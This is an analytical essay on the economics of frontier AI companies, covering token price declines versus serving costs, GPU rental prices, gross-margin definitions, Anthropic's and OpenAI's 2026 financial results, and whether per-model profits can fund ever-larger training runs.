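For a business forecast, Gundlach and colleagues' rate seems the most useful of these, since customers pay for the whole answer. Other researchers have accepted it, though mostly by reusing it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a study of how AI could speed up its own development, gives half the weight in its efficiency estimate to Gundlach and colleagues' figure for open-weight models, and the rest to three other measures. None of these price series runs past March 2026, so they miss most of a year in which chip rents rose sharply.

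### How much of the fall in price is a fall in cost?

A company can cut its price without any change in cost. Suppose it charges $10 for something that costs $4 to serve, and a year later charges $2 for something that costs $1.20. The price has fallen fivefold and the cost 3.3-fold, so its gross margin has dropped from 60% to 40%. Anyone who used the price to measure cost would have missed the drop in margin.

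Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate falling costs from shrinking margins using open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that any provider can run them and sell access. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them. On GPQA-Diamond, the open-weight price fell 4.6-fold a year, against 5.3-fold for all models, and the ratio of 1.15 is a rough measure of shrinking margins on closed models. On competition maths the margin effect was far larger, about 2.5-fold a year. They then divided the GPQA-Diamond figure of 4.6 by the improvement in hardware, which left 3.2-fold a year for what they call algorithmic progress. This covers smaller models, better training and better serving software, and they can't say how much each contributed.

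The estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that hardware gains cut costs by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. The source for that figure is an Epoch analysis, "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which implies a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the estimate to about 3.5-fold, a small change next to the interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

Even the prices of open-weight models are an imperfect measure of cost, since a provider may sell at a loss to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded prices of zero for this reason. Sellers of closed models rarely change a model's price after release, so the price stays flat while better software makes the model cheaper to run, then drops when a cheaper successor comes out. In 2024, the venture capital firm a16z said prices were falling partly because competition from open models had cut margins across the industry.

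Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running open models on rented chips costs between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips are always busy, and twice that if they are busy half the time. Ornn sells data on compute prices, and its paper argues that older chips keep their value, so the assumption of full utilisation deserves some suspicion. Ornn also found that the cheapest open-weight model of similar intelligence did a task for about a fifth of what a closed model costs. Closed models could be more expensive because they are bigger, because their sellers earn more on them, or both.

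Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, showed that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that rents on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 48% between late August and the end of November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. If Anthropic rented every chip at the going rate and its models ran no more efficiently, the cost of serving each dollar of token sales would have risen 2.9-fold. The true rise must have been much smaller, because Anthropic has long contracts and its software keeps improving, but a forecaster would probably be wrong to treat the 49% price cut as a 49% cost cut.

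### Why cheaper tokens don't always mean cheaper tasks

Customers want finished work, and the cost of a piece of work is the cost per token times the number of tokens it takes. If the cost per token falls tenfold in a year, but the customer replaces an assistant that makes 20 calls with an agent that makes 200 calls of the same size, the work costs as much as before.

| | Last year | This year |
| --- | --- | --- |
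| Calls per task | 20 | 200 |
| Tokens per call | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Tokens per task | 0.6 million | 6 million |
| Cost per million tokens | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Cost per task | $2.40 | $2.40 |

The customer probably gets a better result, since the agent can run tests and fix its own mistakes, but the company uses as much compute on the task as before. Caching could cut the cost of the task to about $0.46 if 90% of the agent's tokens were read from the cache at a tenth of the usual cost. Customers may then hand over bigger jobs, which would push the cost back up.

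In 2024 and 2025, the cost of running the best available model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even though the cost of reaching any given score fell. They give the example that if tokens get 10 times cheaper but the next 1% of performance takes 100 times more computation, the best model costs 10 times more to use. When they held the cost of the test fixed, scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast. The effect was much weaker for maths and programming, where they suggest that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) improved the models without adding much to the cost of running them.

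Customers also move to the newest model. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably passed GPT-5 within three months. At a decline of 5.3-fold a year, the cost of matching GPT-5 would have fallen by only about 43% in its four months as OpenAI's flagship. Customers who then moved to a new model at a similar or higher price would hardly have noticed the saving. Customers whose needs don't change, such as a firm that sorts incoming emails, can keep the same level of capability and benefit from the full decline in cost.

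According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI spent about $2.4 billion on inference and hosting in 2024 and about $8.8 billion on inference in 2025. Spending rose 3.7-fold even though any given capability became several times cheaper that year, because the number of users and the tokens per user both grew.

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 79% from October to November 2026, while the average price, weighted by tokens, fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%. A weighted average falls when sellers cut prices or buyers switch to cheaper models, so some of November's growth may have come from customers who switched.

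### Chip rents

Chip rents fell for most of the period that the price studies cover. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The typical price then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the market had expected the decline to continue as Blackwell chips arrived. By February, suppliers had no H100s left to rent on demand.

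SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives several causes for the rise in chip rents. Coding agents and image and video generators greatly increased customers' token use. Memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, so some operators postponed new data centres. AI companies also renewed leases on old chips that would otherwise have come back on the market. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also arranges chip rentals, expected rents to keep rising because it thought AI tools were worth 5 to 10 times what customers paid for them.

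So far the spot market, where renters pay the going rate, has borne this out. Ornn's index for the B200 was $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later, according to the investor Tunguz. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives $8.92 for early December. Under the formula, the cost of serving the model with 1 trillion active parameters would have risen 3.9-fold in nine months, from $0.21 per million input tokens to $0.83. Algorithmic progress at 3.2-fold a year would have cut the cost about 2.4-fold over the same period, so a company renting entirely at spot prices would have paid around 1.6 times as much for the same capability. This may overstate the problem, because SemiAnalysis's index rose 20% over the last three months, while Ornn's rose 40%.

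These rises only partly affect frontier AI companies, because they usually sign contracts for four or five years, often for tens of thousands of chips at once. If a company has 80% of its chips on contract at $4.30 an hour and rents the rest at $8.92, it pays $5.22 on average, and a million input tokens cost it $0.48 instead of $0.40. The more it has to buy at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, the closer its average price gets to the spot price.

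Chip rents showed some signs of easing by the end of November. Parekh reported that SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips. This is probably partly because new US rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which frees up capacity for others. But the index providers Сизов cites saw only a small, one-off dip and no fall in demand. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The added supply makes lower rents in 2027 more likely than another doubling, but the same argument proved wrong for the H100 a year ago.

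Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, a chip from the H100's generation, and SpaceX is offering them to others at about $5 an hour. Going by the formula, the reason may be that H200s are an expensive way to read long prompts. An H200 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at $5 an hour it costs $2.31 to read a million tokens with the large model, compared with $0.93 on a Blackwell chip at $10 an hour. Memory speed matters more for writing, and the H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second to the Blackwell chip's 8, which is slightly more per dollar of rent. An older chip can therefore still be a reasonable choice for writing answers.

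## Do AI companies make money on the usage they sell?

Outsiders can't see the average price a company gets per token or the average cost of serving it, so they usually argue about gross margin instead. Gross margin is an unreliable substitute because companies have some freedom in deciding which costs are direct, so two people can quote very different margins for the same company without either being wrong.

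### Which costs count

Take an invented company with $1,000 million of revenue. The table subtracts its costs one at a time.

| Cost | Amount | Share of revenue left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for paying customers | $350 million | 65% |
| Compute for free users | $150 million | 50% |
| Partners' share of sales | $100 million | 40% |
| Support staff and engineers who run the service | $50 million | 35% |
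| Compute for training and experiments | $400 million | −5% |
| Researchers, sales staff and administration | $150 million | −20% |

The company reports a gross margin of 65% if it counts only the first row as a direct cost and 35% if it counts the first four rows, but it loses $200 million in both cases.

For a forecast, the useful margin includes the costs that grow with sales. A partner's share clearly qualifies, since the partner takes it out of every sale. Support costs grow with the number of customers, though probably more slowly. The cost of serving free users is harder to classify. If the company needs ten free users to gain each new subscriber, serving them is a cost of growth, much like advertising. If it could halve the free allowance and lose hardly any subscribers, it could cut much of that cost at any time. When a company shows advertisements to free users, as OpenAI has begun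 to do, serving those users is a direct cost of the advertising revenue and belongs in the margin.

The definition of gross margin made a large difference for OpenAI in 2024. The technology writer Ed Zitron, in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, puts OpenAI's spending on inference that year at 50% of revenue and its gross margin at 10%. If both figures are right, other direct costs came to another 40% of revenue, and subtracting only inference would have given a margin of 50%, five times too high.

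### Anthropic's results for 2026

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense includes training, as Lorica points out in *Anthropic’s IPO* (2026). The table combines the second- and third-quarter results that Rijo quotes from the amended filing, the first-half totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Sacra's third-quarter compute figure. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter results.

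| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other operating costs | Operating result | Revenue per $1 of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $3.01 billion | −$1.67 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $5.03 billion | +$0.97 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $7.66 billion | −$0.57 billion | $1.72 |
| Nine months | $33.24 billion | $18.81 billion | $15.69 billion | −$1.26 billion | $1.77 |

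Anthropic calls the last column compute efficiency. It was about $0.40 in early 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives just under $0.70 for the last quarter of that year. According to Parekh, revenue grew almost 15-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while compute costs grew fourfold.

The ratio of revenue to compute spending can rise a lot even if the cost and price of a token stay the same. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and its serving cost is 40% of revenue. With $1 billion of revenue, it spends $1.4 billion on compute, a ratio of 0.71. With $10 billion of revenue and the same training budget, it spends $5 billion, a ratio of 2. The gross margin after serving costs is 60% in both cases. So the improvement in Anthropic's ratio since 2025 shows that its revenue has grown faster than its total compute spending, but it doesn't show that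 each request has become more profitable.

Customers paid Anthropic $11.56 billion in the second quarter, and its total operating costs, including training, salaries and the cloud partners' share, were $10.58 billion. Its average price must therefore have been above its average serving cost under any definition of gross margin, though some customers could still have cost more to serve than they paid.

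### The third quarter and short-term compute

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and operating costs rose by $6.9 billion. Compute accounted for $4.3 billion of the increase in costs.

Anthropic attributes the loss to $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of donation charges. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $5.0 billion can't be excluded in the same way, because it is the whole bill for the short-term compute and Anthropic would have had to pay something for the same capacity under any contract. Only the premium over the multi-year price added to the loss, and Anthropic doesn't give its size. The table shows what the third quarter would have looked like at multi-year prices, for three possible premiums.

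| Premium on short-term compute | Same capacity at multi-year prices | Operating result | Revenue per $1 of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $4.0 billion | +$0.4 billion | $1.91 |
| 50% | $3.3 billion | +$1.1 billion | $2.07 |
| 100% | $2.5 billion | +$1.9 billion | $2.30 |

A premium of about 50% would explain nearly all of the fall from $2.08 to $1.72. A premium that large seems plausible, since spot rents for Nvidia's B200 chip more than doubled in six weeks in the spring, and contracts signed before then would have kept the old price. If Anthropic also bought short-term compute in the second quarter, the premium explains less of the fall. Price cuts explain only a little of the fall, since adding back the $600 million they cost would raise the third-quarter ratio only to $1.78.

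Short rentals normally carry some premium even without a shortage, because the owner of the chips takes on more risk. A five-year contract covers most of a chip's useful life, while a chip rented by the quarter may be idle between customers. If the owner expects to rent it out 70% of the time, the hourly price has to be 43% higher to bring in as much money as a chip rented all the time. In a shortage, the owner can charge even more.

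Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. If short-term compute cost 50% more than the rest, it provided about 41% of the capacity. One contract may account for most of the short-term spending. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which Cape Fear Advisors examined, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-centre clusters until May 2029, and either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. That would be $3.75 billion in a full quarter, or three-quarters of the short-term spending if Anthropic counts the contract as short-term.

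Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct. If it does, the ratio should recover without Anthropic raising prices. The risk is that Anthropic would still have to pay for long contracts when demand is weak, whereas it can leave a 90-day contract.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and donation charges. It was 19% in the second quarter (about $2.2 billion) and 15% in the third (about $2.5 billion). Leaving out a one-off donation charge is reasonable, but share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders, so leaving it out is generous. Share-based pay and any smaller adjustments came to about $1.1 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz relays an earlier Bloomberg report, based on a leak, that put the third-quarter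 adjusted margin at 11%, four points below the filed figure.

### What the 85% margin could mean

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo), published just after the filing, gives a much higher figure. The headline doesn't define the margin, but the filing shows that Anthropic kept 52% of its revenue after paying for all compute in the second quarter and 42% in the third, so an 85% margin must leave out most of the compute bill.

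The amount it leaves out depends on the share of compute that went to serving customers. The table gives the margin for several possible shares, first counting only serving compute as a direct cost, then adding 10% of revenue for cloud partners. Lorica reports that 48% of first-half revenue came through the partners' marketplaces, so the partners would keep roughly 10% of revenue if they took a fifth of each sale.

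| Share of compute used for serving | Q2 margin | Q3 margin | Q3 margin after partners' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 86% | 83% | 73% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% | 61% |
| 70% | 66% | 59% | 49% |
| 100% | 52% | 42% | 32% |

An 85% margin would therefore fit a company that used about 30% of its compute to serve customers and the rest for training, experiments and perhaps free users. That split is plausible, since by Zitron's figures OpenAI spent 50% of its 2024 revenue on inference and 75% on training compute, which puts serving at 40% of the total. A 40% share at Anthropic would give margins of 81% and 77% in the two quarters. But the 85% could equally be the margin on a single product or on direct sales alone, so it would be a mistake to apply it to Anthropic's total revenue in a forecast.

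PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated before the filing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter. This now looks too low. Anthropic kept 52% of its revenue after paying for all its compute, including training, so its gross margin could be 44% only if both training and some other cost, such as the partners' share, counted as direct costs. Gross margin calculations don't normally include training costs.

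PitchBook also calculated that, to justify its valuation of $965 billion at the time, Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Anthropic probably has that margin already, even after deducting the partners' share, but the revenue would be four to six times October's run rate.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public through Zitron's reporting, which the *Financial Times* verified. Cape Fear Advisors reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, which means OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. The net loss was $60.4 billion, but about $40 billion of that came from charges outside the operating business, mostly revaluations of financing instruments like those in Anthropic's accounts.

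The operating loss by itself doesn't show that OpenAI sold usage below cost. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference in 2025, which leaves a third of its revenue. Its other costs, about $25 billion, included training, staff and sales. Zitron cites a leaked gross margin of 48% for 2025, which implies direct costs of only $6.8 billion. The $2 billion gap could arise because the leaked figure may exclude inference for free users, or because it leaked before the year was over.

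OpenAI's accounts also depend heavily on its own investors. About half of OpenAI's total costs, and 81% of its cost of revenue, were payments to Microsoft. Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank, supplied about 9% of its revenue. According to Zitron, OpenAI buys its compute at a discount. If a company sells $100 of usage and pays $40 for the compute after a 20% discount, its margin is 60%. At full price, the compute would cost $50 and the margin would be 50%. A forecast that takes OpenAI's costs as given assumes that such terms will last.

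*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises the best figures for 2026, which come from documents that the *Wall Street Journal* saw. The newsletter Augment Pulse gives OpenAI's first-quarter revenue as about $5.7 billion. The next table compares OpenAI's following two quarters with Anthropic's.

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Adjusted margin |
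| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion | −150% |
| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion | −109% |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | about +$2.2 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | about +$2.5 billion | 15% |

OpenAI records some partner sales net, while Anthropic records such sales gross. This makes OpenAI's margin look somewhat worse by comparison. Gross accounting would add the same amount to OpenAI's revenue and costs, so its loss would still be $10.9 billion. If third-quarter revenue rose to $14 billion, in line with the grossed-up run rate, the margin would be −78% instead of −109%. The accounting method therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the two companies.

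OpenAI's margin improved in the third quarter while its loss grew. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion (about 50%) and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion (about 24%), to $20.9 billion. If both had kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would have broken even in about a year. But according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Landymore relays, the annual revenue run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, which would mean fourth-quarter revenue of about $12.5 billion. The adjusted loss would then be $8.4 billion if costs stayed flat and $13.4 billion if they rose another 24%.

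We can't work out the margin on a paid ChatGPT subscription or an API call from this. Serving all its users in the third quarter could have cost OpenAI $6 billion, leaving $4 billion towards other costs, or $10 billion, leaving nothing. Both are consistent with its reported loss. OpenAI's free users make the second case more likely than it would be for Anthropic. Bloomberg also attributed part of the quarter's growth to aggressive price cuts, which would have reduced the margin too.

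### The sceptics' case

In September 2025, more than a year before Anthropic's filing, Zitron made the case against the whole industry. Altman had said that inference was profitable, but Zitron thought this was true only if you ignored training, staff, sales and other indirect costs. Even without training costs, OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024. No model developer had made a profit, and Zitron did not think charging by usage would help, because useful coding agents needed more compute than customers could afford.

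The second point was that some customers may be paying with their investors' money. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, spent 164% of its 2024 revenue on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor, a coding app that Zitron called Anthropic's largest customer, reportedly paid all its revenue to Anthropic. If investors are funding these purchases, an AI company can earn a good margin on sales that won't last. This is a serious problem for a forecast, and it doesn't show up in gross margin.

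Zitron was largely right about OpenAI's losses. When OpenAI expected to lose more than $8 billion in 2025, Zitron predicted compute costs of at least $15 billion and wouldn't have been surprised by a total burn of $20 billion or more. The operating loss was $20.92 billion. Cash burn and operating loss are different measures, but $8 billion was far too low for either. Zitron was wrong that usage-based pricing couldn't produce a profit. Anthropic earns 79% of its revenue from usage fees and made $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 after paying for training.

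Mowshowitz answers the sceptics by calling Anthropic profitable and citing $3.9 billion of operating cash flow in the first half of 2026. Tully adds that Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment, leaving about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. Cash flow is weaker evidence than the second-quarter operating profit because it leaves out share-based pay, can rise when a company pays its bills later, and can include interest on money from investors. Parekh reports that Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June, having raised $110.8 billion in the first half. If the balance averaged $60 billion over the six months and earned 4% a year, it would have brought in $1.2 billion of interest.

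Zitron's point about training has held up better. Models released in the six months before September supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica. A company that stopped training would have much lower costs for a few months, but then customers would start leaving for newer models. Training is therefore more like a running cost than a one-off investment, even though gross margin excludes it. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, thinks Anthropic can become reliably profitable, but says it is unclear from the filing whether the company can keep growing fast enough to pay for the compute it has promised to buy.

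## Can those margins pay for the next model?

Dario Amodei thinks they already can, and that yearly accounts hide this. He argues that each model, treated as a separate company, earns back what it cost. The AI company still loses money because, while one model is earning, the company is already paying for a much more expensive one. The blog post *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes this argument from his conversation with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe.

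### Amodei's example

In Amodei's example, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. The last two rows of the table extend the example by a year in two different ways.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of the next model | Company's result |
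| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026, next model costs ten times more | $20 billion | $100 billion | −$80 billion |
| 2026, next model costs the same | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company's losses still grow about tenfold a year until it stops spending more on each new model than on the last.

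Amodei mentions serving costs but leaves them out of the example. With a gross margin of 50%, a model that cost $100 million and sold $200 million of usage would only break even. To earn twice its cost it would have to sell $400 million. Let k be the gross profit a model earns over its life for each dollar spent developing it, and g the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one. Leaving aside sales staff and administration:

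profit on the model = (k − 1) × development cost

company's result while the model is on sale = (k − g) × development cost

In Amodei's example, k is 2 and g is 10. The next table starts from a $1 billion model with $4 billion of sales in twelve months at a 50% margin, then changes the assumptions.

| Case | Revenue | Gross profit | Profit on the model | Cost of next model | Company's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
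| Starting case | $4 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| Six months on sale | $2 billion | $1 billion | zero | $10 billion | −$9 billion |
| Next model costs 1.5 times as much | $4 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion | $1.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 30% gross margin | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | +$0.2 billion | $10 billion | −$8.8 billion |
| Six months on sale and a 30% margin | $2 billion | $0.6 billion | −$0.4 billion | $10 billion | −$9.4 billion |

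Slower growth in development cost is the only change that makes the company profitable, and it probably comes with slower growth in sales. Once development cost levels off, sales life and margin determine whether the company makes a profit. In the last row k is 0.6, so the company would lose money even if each new model cost the same as the one before.

Amodei sees two ways the cycle could end. Models may become too big to scale up further, which would leave a large and very profitable business. Or they may stop improving, and the company would take a one-time loss on the last one. In the example, if the $10 billion model were no better than the $1 billion one, sales would stay near $2 billion and the company would lose most of the $10 billion. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* adds that an open-weight model might match an expensive closed one within six months, which is the case in the second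 row of the table. For the cycle to continue, customers would also have to value each improvement enough to spend ten times as much as before, which gets harder as the sums grow.

### What GPT-5 earned

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from 7 August to 11 December 2025. OpenAI's finances are known only for the whole company, so the researchers counted everything it sold in those four months, including older models, ChatGPT and the API.

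| Item | Estimate | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6.1 billion | Steady growth from just over $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December |
| Inference, paid and free users | $4.3 billion | The period's share of 2025 inference, in proportion to revenue, plus $0.2 billion of other computing |
| Staff who run the service | $1.2 billion | 40% of pay, mostly in shares |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
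| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion | 1.6 to 2 times 2024 spending |
| Development, mid-April to 7 August | $5.3 billion | 35% of the $15 billion estimated for 2025 |

Gross profit was about $2 billion, a margin of about 30% (90% interval 25% to 45%). After paying for staff, marketing and administration, OpenAI roughly broke even, and then owed Microsoft about 20% of revenue, or $1.2 billion. Gross profit covered well under half of the development cost (k was about 0.35). At that rate of gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed about a year as the flagship to recover its development cost.

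The first version of the study, from January 2026, estimated inference spending at $3.2 billion, which gave a gross margin near 48%. Epoch raised that estimate in March after new information came in. The conclusion holds with either figure, since a 48% margin would have meant $2.9 billion of gross profit, well short of $5.3 billion. It would also hold without OpenAI's free users, who accounted for 40% to 50% of inference spending. Gross profit would then have been $4 billion at most, even if no paying customer had left.

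The choice of development period affects the answer more. Sevilla and colleagues started the period in April, when OpenAI released its o3 model. They regard this as conservative because earlier reasoning models such as o1 probably contributed to GPT-5 too. They also tried adding GPT-5.2, GPT-5's successor. By the end of February 2026 the combined gross profit was about $4 billion, against development costs of more than $7 billion, and they thought the models might break even with three more months of sales. That looks slightly optimistic, because the remaining $3 billion would take more than four months at February's gross profit of $0.7 billion a month, though growing sales would shorten this.

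### Does development carry over to later models?

The usual objection to charging all $5.3 billion to GPT-5 is that some of it also paid for GPT-6. Sevilla and colleagues accept that some of it carries over, but GPT-5 also benefited from earlier work and should be charged a share of that. Suppose half of each four months' development spending goes to the next model to be released and half to the one after. If spending grew 2.3 times a year, the rate Epoch assumed for 2025, OpenAI would have spent about $4 billion in the previous four months. GPT-5's share would then be $2 billion from that period and $2.65 billion from its own, or $4.65 billion in total. That is only 12% less than $5.3 billion, and still more than twice GPT-5's gross profit.

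Carry-over moves costs from one model to another, but the company still has to pay all of them. In 2025, OpenAI made about $4.3 billion in gross profit after inference costs and spent about $15 billion on development.

New evidence suggests that much of development isn't tied to any one model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more.

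A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $120 million in computing. Training needs more precise arithmetic than serving, and a Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes 28 million chip-hours, at $4.30 each. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so the real cost could be several times higher. Anthropic's total compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the share that served customers at less than a third. That leaves about $6 billion or more, enough for about fifty runs of this size, far more than the number of models Anthropic released. Most of the money must have gone on experiments, abandoned runs, larger models and work on future models.

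Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example of carry-over, taken from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability were 130, 133 and 140. The gains came from later training, so Anthropic probably got several products out of one large investment or several very similar ones.

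This helps Amodei's case but also weakens it. If methods matter more than the size of the final run, a rival that learns the methods can build a similar model for a few hundred million dollars. Competitors can also learn what Anthropic carries over to its next model, which would shorten the time each model sells at a good price.

### Anthropic's margin against its development bill

Anthropic's figures support Amodei much better than OpenAI's do. Kahn reports that serving customers' tokens cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion, so the gross margin was 85%, which is probably the source of the figure in Palazzolo's headline. This margin excludes the cloud partners' share and may exclude the cost of serving free users.

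On this measure gross profit was $13.9 billion, and the remaining compute, about $6.5 billion, was for development. Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 training spending at $4.1 billion. Six months of gross profit therefore covered eighteen months of compute for development ($10.6 billion), with $3.3 billion left over. If the partners kept 10% of revenue, $1.7 billion would be left.

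Researchers' pay and other operating costs were more than what was left, so Anthropic had an operating loss of about $0.7 billion for the half-year. Still, the difference from GPT-5 is large, probably mainly because Anthropic has fewer free users to serve and its revenue grew far faster than its compute spending.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's total compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly 1.5 times the $34 billion of revenue it is on course for this year. Anthropic can keep up fourfold growth in compute spending only while its revenue grows at least as fast. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 47% and its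 compute spending rose 77%. If those rates continued for two more quarters, compute would take about 84% of revenue.

### Compute commitments as a fixed cost

The calculations so far assume that a company buys compute as it needs it. But frontier AI companies sign most of their compute contracts years ahead, and they owe much of the money even if demand falls short. Such a contract is a fixed cost, and it is hard to divide between serving and development because a company can often move the same chips from one to the other.

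Fixed costs make profit rise quickly when sales grow and fall quickly when they don't. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives an example of profit rising this way. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute improved between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and in its prospectus the company attributes this to revenue growing faster than the capacity it had already committed to.

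On 2 November 2026 Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September. Eight days later it raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of the total is due before the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The twelve-month figure is a better test than the total of whether Anthropic can pay, because the revenue needed to cover it is easier to estimate.

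The amount due in those twelve months is slightly more than $67.8 billion, which is four times third-quarter revenue. At the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute, $70 billion of compute would correspond to about $120 billion of revenue. The next table shows the results at different rates of revenue growth, starting from the run rate of $71 billion at the end of September. Compute is fixed at $70.7 billion, and other costs are assumed to take a third of revenue, as they did in the third quarter without the donation charge.

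| Monthly growth | Revenue, year to September 2027 | Left after other costs | Operating result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $71 billion | $47 billion | −$23 billion |
| 4.5%, the pace of August and September | $94 billion | $62 billion | −$8 billion |
| 6.5% | $106 billion | $71 billion | about zero |
| 8.5% | $120 billion | $80 billion | +$10 billion |
| 14%, October's pace | $172 billion | $115 billion | +$44 billion |

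Anthropic would break even if revenue grew by about 6.5% a month, faster than its growth in late summer but less than half October's pace. The top row probably understates the loss, since salaries and administrative costs wouldn't fall with sales. The bottom row overstates the profit, because Anthropic would need far more compute to serve that much usage.

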